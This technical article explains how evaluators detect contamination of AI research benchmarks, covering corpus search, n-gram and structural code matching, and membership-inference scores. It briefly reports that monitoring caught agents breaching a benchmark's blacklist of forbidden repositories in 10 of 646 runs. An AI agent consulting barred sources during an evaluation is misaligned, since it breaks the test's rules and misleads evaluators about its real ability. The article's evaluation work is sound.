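# Detecting memorization of machine learning papers, code and competition solutions in language models

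## What it means for a model to have memorized a paper, repository or competition solution

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. AI agents are language models that can run commands, write files and work through many steps unattended. Companies and independent testers now measure how well these agents do machine learning research, usually by giving them work that people have already finished, such as replicating a published paper or entering a past data science competition. The known result makes grading possible, but it is also public, and the code and the winners' explanations of their methods usually are too. If a model was trained on that material, a good score may come partly from memory, a problem testers call contamination.

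Outsiders can rarely check a model's training data for a particular paper. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, describes the model's training data as diverse datasets that went through a filtering pipeline, but lists none of them. Evaluators of such a model have to infer from its behavior whether it was trained on the paper.

### The evaluations concerned

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) draws 100 replication tasks from papers at NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's main conferences. One paper presents SharpZO, a way of adapting an image-and-text model by running it forwards only, without the usual backward pass of training. The agent gets the paper's source text, links to any released materials, a limited amount of GPU time and the figure to hit: 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. It succeeds if an experiment it ran itself lands within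 tolerance of that figure. Remembering the released code could help the agent a good deal, but remembering the figure would not, because the task states it and the grader gives zero for a number copied from the paper.

It is hard to tell from the scores how much memorized code helps. The best agents reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained weights, 27% of those without weights, and 15% of those without code. An agent without code has far more to write, so the last drop may not come from the loss of memorized code.

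*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference from scratch, without the original code. A blacklist barred the agents from the original authors' repositories and from other people's replications online, and monitoring found 10 breaches in 646 runs. A blacklist only restricts what an agent can look up during the test, so the underlying model may already have been trained on the code.

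In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built by the research organisation Epoch AI and the evaluation group METR, an agent must reimplement a whole program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original program, read its documentation and try sample tests, and its own program's output must match the original's exactly, including on hidden tests. One of the 25 targets is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines of Go. Claude Opus 4.7 reimplemented it in 14 hours for $251, failing only one edge case in 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The target programs are open source, and Epoch AI thinks it likely that models have trained on the original code. In other benchmarks, the agent writes only part of a repository. Salunkhe and colleagues describe one of these, AutoExperiment, in which the agent works in a paper's own code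 with up to five functions masked.

The website Kaggle hosts competitions in building predictive models. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 finished competitions into tests, including OpenVaccine, in which entrants predicted how mRNA vaccines degrade. An AI agent receives the competition's description and data, has up to 24 hours on a machine with one GPU, and submits a file of predictions. A grader scores the file and awards the medal that the score would have earned on the human leaderboard. The rules forbid the agent from looking up solutions online, where many entrants have published notebooks (documents that mix code and commentary) and winners have described their approaches in the competition's forum.

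These benchmarks become outdated quickly. CORE-Bench, in which agents rerun a paper's released code, is effectively saturated. In September 2026 OpenAI still tested GPT-6 Astra on Kaggle problems, but it used a revised set of 72 that kept the most informative 2024 tasks and replaced the saturated ones with problems from 2025 and 2026. The document reporting that test also includes five tests of AI self-improvement, and PaperBench is not among them. MirrorCode has a running leaderboard, and nobody has fully solved it. *NatureBench* (2026) also lists LMR-Bench, on recovering the experiments of language-modelling papers, and FIRE-Bench, in which agents get a high-level question and have to rediscover a known finding. New tasks help only temporarily, because a paper from 2025 may be in the training data of any model trained after it came out.

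### Exposure, verbatim memorization, recall and use

Saying that a model "has memorized" a paper can mean any of four things. Exposure means that the document, or a copy of it, was in the training data. (Texts in the training data are called members, and all others non-members.) Verbatim memorization is the ability to reproduce a passage from the training data word for word. Recall is the ability to state a document's specific content, such as a reported score, without the document in the prompt. Use, which is what spoils a benchmark, means that the model draws on remembered content while solving a task.

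Models usually don't memorize their training data verbatim. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, using functions from the known training data of four open models. They gave each model a function's signature and up to 250 tokens (word pieces) of the text before it, then compared the continuation with the original. They did the same with a reference model, usually an earlier version that had not yet gone through the training stage being tested. Depending on the model and the programming language, the exposed model reproduced 0.3 to 1.0% of the functions nearly word for word when the reference model did not.

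A model can also reproduce a passage and still be unable to answer questions about it. Chan and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's base model could reproduce several rows of the data table from Kaggle's Titanic competition when given the first few. Without those rows as a prompt, it might not be able to state what the ninth row contains. In *LogitTrace*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected competition maths problems whose text a model could complete exactly, and then reworded them. Llama-3.1-8B completed all the originals, since they were selected on that basis, but only 4.3% of the reworded versions. Completing a reworded problem differs from stating a fact from it, but the drop suggests that much of what the model had stored was wording.

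A model may be able to recall a paper's results without using them when it does a task. In *ReplicationBench*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had agents replicate published astrophysics papers after masking the results in the manuscripts. One simple task was to count the stars in a catalogue that meet certain criteria (the answer is 864,268). To test how much the models could answer from memory, the researchers removed the tools for running code and required a guess on every task. Depending on the model, between 1.8 and 8.3% of the answers were right, and a few of those may have been luck or good estimation. In the final runs, with the tools restored and a better prompt, the researchers saw no evidence of guessing. Epoch AI reports something similar for MirrorCode, where models failed to rebuild some programs they had shown signs of memorizing and rebuilt several for which they had shown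 no such signs.

A model can also use training material without having memorized it verbatim. Meeus and colleagues ran the generated functions as well as reading them, and found that 0.3 to 3.4% behaved like the training function but shared little of its text. An agent can borrow a Kaggle winner's overall strategy without repeating a line of the winner's code, and Chan and colleagues concede that such borrowing is hard to detect.

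### Tokens, probabilities and the two phases of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a number such as 79.42 may take several. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To score an existing text, an evaluator feeds it in and reads off, at each position, the probability that the model gave to the token that really follows. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole passage. The product soon becomes unmanageably small, so people add up logarithms instead. For a text *y* that follows a prompt *x*, He and colleagues write the sum as

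log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

and divide it by the number of tokens so that long and short texts become comparable.

If 79.42 is split into the tokens "79", "." and "42", a model that never saw the SharpZO paper might give them probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.01 (all the probabilities here are invented). Their product is 0.00045, a log-probability of −7.7. A model that has learned the results might give 0.6, 0.99 and 0.7, whose product is 0.42, a log-probability of −0.9. Nearly all of the difference comes from the digits, because the decimal point is easy to predict either way. Much of any document is also easy to predict, so a high average token probability is weak evidence of memorization on its own, though Chan and colleagues did use it as a sign of GPT-4o's familiarity with competition pages and winners' posts.

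Chan and colleagues took that measurement on the base model, which is the model produced by training on raw text (pretraining). A base model continues the text it is given. Post-training, through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, turns it into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. The agent tested on the benchmark is normally the post-trained model. Chan and colleagues worked at OpenAI and had access to the base model behind it, which outside researchers often lack.

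### Levels of access

The tests that can be run depend on how much of the model is open. In the table, membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Dataset inference does the same for a whole collection, using a statistical test that pools weak evidence from many texts.

| What the evaluator can reach | Tests this allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
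| Training corpus | Searching for the document and its copies, which settles exposure directly | OLMo-3, StarCoder |
| Weights | Reading the model's internal layers; training it further on chosen texts; everything in the rows below | Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.1 |
| Token probabilities | Scoring documents; membership inference and dataset inference from those scores | An interface that returns log-probabilities |
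| Written output only (black-box access) | Asking for continuations or reported results; rewording the task; comparing the agent's code with the original | A chat assistant |

A detection method can be more sensitive when it has access to the model's weights. *LogitTrace*, by He and colleagues, uses them to convert the model's internal state at each layer into probabilities for the digits of the answer, then looks at how early those probabilities settle. They tend to settle in earlier layers on contaminated problems. With Qwen-2.5-7B, this method flagged 63% of the reworded problems, while exact completion flagged 17%. However, the clean problems were newer and came partly from other sources, so the detector may have partly learned those differences rather than signs of memorization.

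### Measuring how often a test is wrong

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator tries a test on 200 papers of known status and flags every paper that scores above a cutoff.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 members | 20 | 80 |
| 100 non-members | 1 | 99 |

The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, here 20%. Many papers call this rate "recall", which is unrelated to a model's recall of a document. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the test flags, here 1%. Precision is the share of flagged papers that are members, here 20 of 21, or about 95%. Unlike the two rates, precision also depends on how many members are in the pool, and it falls when they are rare.

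All three figures change with the cutoff, but the area under the curve (AUC) avoids choosing one. It is the probability that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose the ranking behind the table has 20 members at the top, then 15 non-members, then the other 80 members, then the last 85 non-members. The top 20 members rank above all 100 non-members, and the other 80 rank above 85 of them. Members therefore rank higher in 8,800 of the 10,000 possible pairings, and the AUC is 0.88, which looks like a good test. But an evaluator who will accept only one false accusation in a hundred can flag only the top 20 members. Flagging any of the other 80 would mean also flagging 15 non-members. A few non-members with very high scores, perhaps papers in unusually conventional prose, can cause this.

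A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most contaminated problems. When He and colleagues translated their problems into French, *LogitTrace* kept an AUC of 0.837 on Qwen-2.5-7B but flagged only 20% of the contaminated problems, while wrongly flagging 1.5% of the clean ones. For claiming that a particular model has seen a particular document, the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate is more useful than AUC. Meeus and colleagues report that a language model judging whether two functions do the same thing reached a true-positive rate of 68% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

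### Why papers, repositories and competition solutions are hard cases

The functions that Meeus and colleagues tested had bodies of 10 to 50 lines, and the texts in *LogitTrace* were single maths problems. A paper has many thousands of tokens, most of them predictable, so an average over all of them can hide the few digits that would reveal memorization. A model may have memorized only one file in a repository of 16,000 lines, so there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether it has memorized the repository.

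An evaluator also has to choose which text to test. The same paper exists as a preprint, often in several versions, as a conference publication and as LaTeX source. It may also have a supplement with material that appears nowhere else (Salunkhe and colleagues searched the supplements because some authors put their code only there). The evaluator's copy may not be the one in the training data. Formulas and tables make the mismatch worse. In LaTeX source, a results table is a run of numbers, ampersands and commands, while text extracted from the PDF may have the same numbers in another order with no separators, so a model processes the two as different strings of tokens.

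Code has even more near-copies because programmers fork repositories, copying them and then editing the copies. The exposed OLMo-3-32B model completed Python functions from one corpus near-verbatim 1.6% of the time, but the reference model did so 1.2% of the time. Meeus and colleagues suggest that the reference model may have trained on nearly identical code from elsewhere, or that the functions may have been boilerplate, code so conventional that a model can predict it without having seen the particular file. A raw match is therefore poor evidence that a model trained on the file being tested.

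Second-hand accounts can cause a test to miss contamination or to wrongly suggest that a model memorized the original source. A winning Kaggle method appears in forum posts, notebooks and blogs as well as in the winner's own code, and a model trained on the posts can apply the method even if the code was not in its training data. A test for memorization of the code would then be negative, although the benchmark score was still inflated. Conversely, a model that can state a paper's headline result may have learned it from a blog post or a later paper's comparison table rather than from the paper itself.

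## Searching public training corpora for the document

A text search is a good first test because it needs no access to the model. It can establish whether the document was in the training data only if the developer has published the training corpus. For most models, the evaluator can search only public collections that the developer may also have used, so a match is indirect evidence.

### Matching runs of words

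The usual method looks for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The tokens here are often whole words instead of a model's own word pieces. The evaluator takes four steps:

1. Normalise the text, so that trivial differences do not block a match. The routine in *MixtureVitae* (2025), a paper on an open training dataset, standardises variant characters, puts everything in lower case, splits the text into tokens and drops common words such as "the".
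2. Cut the text into every possible run of n tokens, moving forward one token at a time.
3. Look up each run in the corpus.
4. Report the share of runs that the corpus contains.

Suppose a paper contains the (invented) sentence "SharpZO reaches 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT without any backward pass", and a blog post in the corpus repeats it but has "with no" instead of "without any". If we keep the common words, the sentence has ten tokens.

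| n | Runs in the sentence | Runs also in the blog post | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 0% |

At n = 8, the search misses a nearly verbatim copy because every run of eight words includes a changed word. The search finds the copy at n = 2, but one of the six matches is "backward pass", which would also appear in many unrelated papers.

Developers who clean their training data use different match lengths. The scan in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, used 8 tokens for questions instead of the tool's default of 5. *Tmax* (2026), on training agents to work in a terminal, used 13 tokens to reduce chance matches.

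Even a 13-word match may be only boilerplate. The first 13 words of the MIT licence, "Permission is hereby granted, free of charge, to any person obtaining a copy", appear in a great many repositories. A reference with a long author list can be identical in hundreds of papers, and the lines that import numpy, pandas and matplotlib at the top of a Kaggle notebook also come to about 13 words. An evaluator has to remove such passages before counting matches, or give common runs of words less weight, as the K2-Horizon scan did. Ordinary prose can also produce misleading matches. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), three benchmarks had noticeably more 13-word matches with a web corpus than the other nine, but the matches came from shared background passages and did not contain leaked answers.

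A scan that checks only some positions can also miss matches. A copied passage of 10 tokens contains only three 8-token runs, so a program that checks every tenth position will probably miss it. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that this setting, the default in the tool the K2-Horizon team used, left 7.61% of benchmark entries at risk of escaping the scan, while checking every third position left none.

Searching for matching runs of n words will not find a translation or a thorough paraphrase, whatever the value of n. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) therefore combines matching on runs of 8 and 13 words with embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, and uses Claude Opus 4.6 to judge the close candidates.

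### Exact search over internet-scale text

Reading through terabytes of text for every query would take far too long, so search systems build an index first. A suffix array, one kind of index, sorts all the endings of a text alphabetically. For the text "banana" these are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. Every occurrence of "ana" begins one of these endings, and sorting puts those endings side by side (ana, anana), so the system can count the occurrences by finding the block and measuring its length. A suffix array can take up much more space than the text itself, six times as much in one earlier index.

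Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, used a more compact structure from bioinformatics called the FM-index. Instead of the text, it stores a compressed list of the letters that come before each sorted ending, along with a sample of the positions. A search runs backwards through the query. To find "ana" in "banana", it starts from the three endings that begin with "a". The letters before them are n, n and b, so "na" occurs twice. The letter before each "na" is an "a", so "ana" also occurs twice. The number of steps depends on the length of the query, not the size of the corpus.

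The index takes up 44% as much space as the text. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine, and the conference version, *Infini-gram mini* (2025), reports a total of 83 terabytes. The indexed text includes the Pile (an older mixture of web pages, papers and code), the filtered web corpus DCLM-baseline and several 2025 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Anyone can search it through a web page, so an evaluator can paste in a sentence from a paper and see within seconds how many times it appears.

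To measure contamination, Xu and colleagues cut each benchmark question into strings of 50 characters, starting a new string at every word, and searched the corpus for each string. They called a question dirty if at least 80% of its strings appeared there, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and clean below that. In DCLM-baseline, 40.1% of the reading passages in SQuAD and 27.7% of the exam questions in MMLU were dirty. Code benchmarks had far fewer dirty questions. HumanEval, which consists of 164 short Python exercises, had none in the Pile or DCLM-baseline, and SWE-bench, which is built from real bug fixes, had one in 500 in a January 2025 crawl.

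A dirty question need not come with its answer. GPT-4o-mini read the text around one matching string for each dirty entry and sorted the entries into four kinds:

| Kind of match | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer as in the benchmark | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
| Question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
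| False positive | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

The false positives were very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also occurred in an unrelated dialogue. The false-positive percentages are shares of the flagged entries, so they suggest a precision of 97 to 99% but do not give the false-positive rate. The study did not measure how many copies the search missed. The matching is exact and case-sensitive, so it can miss copies with small differences. For a replication task, finding a paper's abstract without its results is comparable to finding a question without its answer.

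Results also vary widely from one crawl to the next. The project's public bulletin, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, lists 0.7% of the school maths problems in GSM8K as dirty in one 2025 snapshot, 74.2% in the next and 7.3% in the one after. In an earlier snapshot, most of the GSM8K matches came from a single dataset that reused the questions, so one source may cause such a jump.

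### Matching code by text and by structure

Exact search works poorly on code because renaming a variable changes every string that contains it. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, used looser matching and searched for the solutions, whereas Xu and colleagues searched for the questions. They compared the reference solutions of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems, with the GitHub part of the Pile and 60 gigabytes of Python from The Stack, an open collection of source code.

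Riddell and colleagues first measured surface similarity. They moved a window as long as the solution through the corpus one character at a time. At each position, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other and converted the count to a scale on which 100 meant identical. They then scored the 500 closest programs for each solution with Dolos, a plagiarism detector made for teaching. Dolos converts a program into its syntax tree, which leaves out names and indentation, and compares runs of elements from the trees. They used the higher of the two scores.

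Each score detected copies that the other missed. A commented-out solution scored 91 on the surface and 0 on structure, because Dolos ignores code inside comments. A function that checks a list for repeated values scored 79 on the surface and 93 on structure, because the match used different names.

In the Pile, 12.2% of HumanEval solutions and 3.6% of MBPP solutions had a match scoring 100. The figures for The Stack were 18.9% and 20.8%, even though its makers had filtered it for both benchmarks by string matching. Xu and colleagues found no contaminated HumanEval questions in the Pile, and this contrast is a good reason to search for a task's solution as well as its description.

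However, some of the perfect matches were not copies, because short programs often have the same structure by chance. For example, one MBPP solution counts the numbers in a list that are zero or more, and its perfect structural match counts those that are zero or less.

StarCoderBase-15.5B, which was trained on The Stack, solved 71% of the 104 MBPP problems whose solutions were in The Stack and 34% of the others. Those 104 problems don't seem to have been easier, because CodeGen-NL-16B, which was trained on the Pile, solved 11.5% of them and 19.6% of all the MBPP problems. The same comparison between models isn't possible on HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 solutions found in the Pile were also in The Stack.

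Structural search now takes much less computation. In *SWHForest*, Pennino, Gurioli and colleagues (2026) removed all names and values from the syntax trees of 341 million functions, methods and classes and stored a short fingerprint of each, so that finding a renamed copy is a simple lookup. In the Python part, they found matches for 15 of HumanEval's 164 tasks and 227 of 496 MBPP tasks. Manual inspection confirmed the same task logic in 10 of the 15 HumanEval matches and 39 of 50 sampled MBPP matches. The other inspected matches were generic one-liners. The lookup misses copies in which someone has added or removed a statement.

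### What the open corpora hold

Two open corpora are good places to search for research material. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a data pool that includes 101 million academic PDFs, 3.95 million arXiv documents in LaTeX and 167 million GitHub files. An evaluator should search the mix the model trained on rather than the full pool, because the mix leaves out some of the PDF text and repeats the arXiv text more than twice on average. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a training set that combines GitHub code with Kaggle notebooks and arXiv papers.

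| Material | Form in these corpora | What to search for |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | LaTeX; StarCoder2's copy has no preambles, comments, macros or bibliographies | Sentences from the body of the paper |
| Papers from PDFs | Extracted plain text | Short runs of prose, away from formulas |
| GitHub repositories | One snapshot of the main branch, minus near-duplicate files | Distinctive lines, in any repository |
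| Kaggle notebooks | Code and commentary without output | Lines of code, not printed scores |

Text extracted from a paper's PDF can be in a different order from its LaTeX source because typesetting moves figures and tables to other pages, as *TexOCR* (2026) notes. Extraction also introduces errors. According to *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs* (2025), no public tool consistently converts PDFs without mistakes, least of all in formulas. It is therefore best to prepare both forms. For the LaTeX form, the pipeline in *RECAP* (2025) downloads the source, finds the main file, inserts the files it refers to and expands custom macros. It also deletes tables, which an evaluator interested in reported results should keep.

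LaTeX comments make useful search strings because the PDF does not show them. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) counted more than 12 million comments in the sources of about 92,000 papers. A match on a distinctive comment suggests that the corpus contains the paper's LaTeX source. If the corpus strips comments, the lack of a match is not evidence that the paper is absent.

The evaluator should also search for each preprint version, since authors correct numbers and rewrite abstracts between versions. Public peer reviews are also worth searching because they may quote the main result.

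Software Heritage, the archive behind The Stack v2, stores identical files only once and identifies them by a checksum, as *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (2019) explains. An evaluator can use a file's checksum to find exact copies in any fork, but changing one character changes the checksum. Vendored copies, which are libraries that programmers have pasted into their own projects, often contain such changes.

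Deduplication also makes repository names an unreliable guide to which files the dataset contains. Lozhkov and colleagues grouped similar files and kept one from each group, preferring repositories with more stars and forks. The dataset may therefore include a file from someone else's copy but not from the paper's own repository. An earlier version of The Stack came with a tool called "Am I in The Stack", which lets developers check whether the dataset includes their code. Even when a repository is listed, an evaluator still needs to search for the file's contents.

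Deduplication may also keep an old version of a file. In *Git History Is a Pangenome*, Chopra (2026) ran a standard deduplication script on the full histories of 306 repositories, and it kept the current version of only about half the files. He also traced the bug fixes behind SWE-bench and found each in a median of 18 later versions of the files it changed. A checksum search for the fixed file would find only one version. Chopra instead counted a version as containing the fix if it had at least 90% of the fix's substantive added lines. This test is sometimes wrong because the lines already existed before the fix in 9.1% of cases for fixes of one or two lines and 2.8% for longer ones.

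Notebooks need to be converted to scripts before searching a corpus that stores them that way. A notebook is a JSON file in which every line of code is a quoted string, so its raw text will not match the script version. Lozhkov and colleagues started with 3.6 million Kaggle notebooks and kept 580,000 after cleaning and deduplication. *On the Relation between Code Quality and Machine Learning Performance* (2026) counted 8 million notebooks in Kaggle's public data in January 2026, of which 414,129 could be linked to a competition submission. An evaluator has to search web crawls for winners' forum posts, since these are not notebooks.

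### What a hit or a miss proves

If the developer has not disclosed its training corpus, finding the document in a public corpus makes it likely that the training data included it, because developers collect text from the same websites and code archives. The evidence is stronger if several public corpora contain the document and if the copies date from before the model's training cutoff. A copy that appeared after the cutoff shows only that the text is public now.

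The developer may have filtered the document out, but a filter aimed at benchmarks will often leave it in. The scan in *Tmax*, for example, compared training tasks with the benchmarks' task descriptions. If a replication benchmark has newly written instructions, such a scan can remove every copy of them but leave the original paper, its repository and blog posts about it.

Failing to find a document in public corpora is only weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on it. The document may be in a crawl that nobody has indexed, or in text that the developer licensed from a publisher. The Stack v2 leaves out code under copyleft licences, which require derived works to stay open, but other developers may include it. Training sets also contain altered copies. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes code data that includes rewritten code and translations between programming languages,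 and a search for the original lines would miss both. Post-training data can also include tasks and worked solutions that were never on the public web. An evaluator who finds no match therefore still has to test the model itself.

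## Scoring a text by the probabilities a model gives its words

Training on a text raises the probabilities a model gives its tokens, so a document whose tokens get high probabilities may have been in the training data. But a model will give high probabilities to a licence notice even if it didn't train on that copy, and it may give low probabilities to a table of results that it did train on. Most scores in use therefore try to correct for how predictable the text would be if the model hadn't trained on it.

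### The main scores

Suppose a paper contains the phrase "batch size of 937". Given the text before each word, a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of "batch", "size" and "of", and 0.001 to "937". (The phrase and probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token.) In the formulas below, pₜ is the probability of token t, and n is the number of tokens.

| Score | Formula | Result for the phrase | Sign of membership |
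|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | −(1/n) Σ log pₜ | 1.806 | Low |
| Zlib | Average loss ÷ compressed size in bytes | 1.806 ÷ 25 = 0.072 | Low |
| Reference | Average loss − average loss under a reference model | 1.806 − 2.382 = −0.576 | Low |
| Min-K% | Average loss over the K% least probable tokens | 6.908 (K = 25) | Low |
| Min-K%++ | Average of (log pₜ − μₜ) ÷ σₜ over the lowest K% | −0.95 (K = 25) | High |

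The loss of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, which is 0.105 for each of the three easy words and 6.908 for "937". Average loss makes no correction for how predictable the text is, so boilerplate that the model has never seen can easily beat a memorized list of hyperparameters. (Perplexity, another common measure, is the exponential of the average loss and ranks texts in the same order.)

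Zlib is an ordinary compression program that shortens a file by replacing repeated strings. A line of 500 zeros has a low loss because it is repetitive, but it also compresses to almost nothing, so dividing the loss by the compressed size makes the line look less familiar. Zlib only detects repetition within the text itself, so the correction hardly affects the MIT licence, which contains little repetition but is one of the most widely copied texts in software. The score also depends on length, because it divides the average loss by the total compressed size. Of two equally predictable passages, the longer one will look more familiar, so an evaluator should compare passages of the same length.

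A reference model deals with the licence better, because both models predict it well and the two losses cancel out. In the example, the reference model gives similar probabilities to the first three words but gives "937" a probability of only 0.0001, which suggests that the model under test may have seen the phrase. Subtracting the losses is equivalent to taking the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so this is also known as a ratio score. A suitable reference model is hard to find, because it should have trained on the same kind of text but not on this document, and developers all collect text from the same web. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several reference models and found that most of them worked poorly, even in combination. The score can also produce false positives, since a model that is better at machine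 learning than the reference model will have a lower loss on papers it has never seen.

Min-K% scores a text using only its least probable tokens. An unseen text will usually contain a few tokens that the model gives a very low probability, and a memorized text should contain fewer. This suits papers, in which a handful of numbers may be the only sign of memorization. But the least probable tokens in a document are often typos or PDF conversion errors, which may not be in the copy the model trained on.

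Average loss can also be very sensitive to such errors. Duan and colleagues took passages of up to 200 words from a model's training data and replaced one token in each with a random one. The loss score flagged none of the altered passages as training data, at a cutoff where it wrongly flagged 10% of passages the model had not trained on. When they replaced 5% of the tokens in arXiv passages with words of similar meaning, it flagged 2.5% of the passages. An evaluator with a slightly different version of a paper could therefore get a negative result even though the model trained on the paper.

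Min-K%++ adjusts a token's score for how widely the model spread its probability at that position. If the model gives the batch size "937" a probability of 0.001 (a log-probability of about −6.9), that is unremarkable when hundreds of batch sizes were about equally likely, but unusually low when nearly all the probability went to 256. The score subtracts the expected log-probability at that position (μ) from the token's log-probability and divides the result by the standard deviation (σ), with μ and σ calculated over the model's whole vocabulary. "937" scores −0.95 with μ = −5 and σ = 2, and −5.9 with μ = −1 and σ = 1. The calculation needs the probability of every possible token at every position, but many interfaces return only the top few.

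Scores more complex than plain likelihood may not be worth the extra work. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, gave a model the first 50 tokens of 1,000 passages from its training data, generated 20 continuations of each, and used the scores to pick out the true continuation. Most scores did about as well as plain likelihood. Min-K% did slightly better, and Min-K%++ was consistently worse.

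### Averaging probabilities or their logarithms

Some evaluators average the probabilities instead of their logarithms, and this can change which text looks more familiar. For "batch size of 937", the mean probability is 0.675, but the geometric mean, which is equivalent to averaging the logarithms, is only about 0.16. If all four tokens in a second phrase have a probability of 0.5, both of its averages are 0.5. The first phrase then looks more familiar than the second by mean probability but less familiar by average loss.

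The two averages also respond differently to learning. If training raised the probability of "937", the one informative word in the phrase, from 0.001 to 0.1, the mean probability would rise only from 0.675 to 0.70, while the geometric mean would rise from 0.16 to 0.52. In a long document, the mean probability mostly measures how conventional the writing is. The geometric mean is sensitive to very improbable words, so a few garbled characters can make a memorized page look new.

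### The familiarity test in MLE-bench

Chan and colleagues used mean probability to investigate whether GPT-4o did better at the Kaggle competitions it knew more about. Their concern was borrowed strategies, which their plagiarism detector could easily miss. They tested for this in four steps:

1. For each of the 75 competitions, they collected the main competition page and the five most popular discussion posts, which were typically by winners explaining their methods.
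2. They ran these texts through GPT-4o's base model and calculated the mean token probability, which they called the model's familiarity with a document.
3. They averaged the results to get one familiarity score for each competition.
4. They plotted familiarity against GPT-4o's performance, on a scale set by the score of Kaggle's sample submission and the score needed for a gold medal.

They found no correlation. In a second experiment, they rewrote the competition descriptions and also found no effect. They concluded that contamination had a minimal effect on their results.

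The familiarity test is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, partly because it covers only 75 competitions. At the usual 5% significance level, a sample of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about 0.32 or more. If the true correlation were 0.2, the test would miss it about 60% of the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 194 competitions.

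The test only detects differences between competitions, so even a very large sample would not reveal contamination that was equally strong in all of them. If GPT-4o had been trained on the winners' posts for all 75 competitions and gained about the same advantage from each, every score would be inflated, but there would be no correlation.

The familiarity score also depends on things other than exposure. A post in plain, fluent English will get a higher mean probability than one full of code, links and abbreviations, even if the model has seen neither. Posts about popular competitions are also easier to predict, because their datasets and methods are widely discussed online. These differences could hide a real effect of memorization or create a false one. For example, Chan and colleagues note that older competitions may be easier for today's agents because methods have improved since. If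 older competitions are also more widely discussed, familiarity and performance could rise together without any memorization of solutions.

The result also depends on which documents are scored. A forum post describes a solution but is not the solution code, and a model might have trained on a winner's notebook without having seen the post. Including the competition page dilutes the measurement, because the page contains no solution and the agent receives its text as part of the task.

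Finally, GPT-4o may have been too weak an agent to benefit from what it had memorized. Even with the best of the three agent programs that Chan and colleagues tried, it won a medal in only 8.7% of attempts. Knowing that the winner combined several large neural networks helps an agent little if it cannot get them to run. A stronger agent could benefit from the same memorized information.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not rule out subtler effects of contamination, and that they can make no guarantees about future models. Their result is reasonable evidence that familiarity with popular posts did not strongly determine which competitions GPT-4o did well on. Anyone repeating the test on a current model could improve it by scoring the solution code separately from the posts, subtracting the loss of a reference model, and comparing competitions of similar age and difficulty.

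### Results on matched members and non-members

Many tests can overestimate how well these scores work, because their members were older than their non-members and a score could separate the two groups by topic or vocabulary. When researchers match the groups properly, most of the apparent success disappears.

Duan and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind on language models. They tested the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, using members from the Pile's training portion and non-members from its test portion. For most kinds of text, every score had an AUC below 0.6. On arXiv papers, the AUC for the largest model was 0.53 with average loss and 0.56 with a reference model. GitHub code was the exception, with an AUC of 0.69 for zlib.

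They offer two explanations. A large model is usually trained on each text only about once, among billions of others, so a single text has little effect on the model. The boundary between members and non-members is also blurred, because much of an unseen document may already appear in pieces in the training data. In the average GitHub file from the test portion, 77% of seven-token runs also appeared in the training portion.

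These scores take little computation, so a method that uses more might do better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), one of the strongest known. They trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of a collection of web texts, so each text was in the training data of about half the models. For each text, they compared the tested model's loss with the losses of the reference models trained on it and the losses of those that weren't, to see which set it resembled more.

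Hayes and colleagues first tested models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, trained once on each text, with a typical amount of data for their size. The best AUC was 0.699, and the largest model gave only 0.553. One model reached 0.753 when trained on about a seventh of the typical amount of data. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the AUC by just 0.2%. They regard these figures as an upper limit on what scores that need less computation could achieve in the same setting. An outside evaluator could not run LiRA on a commercial model, because LiRA requires training many similar models on data that may include the suspect text.

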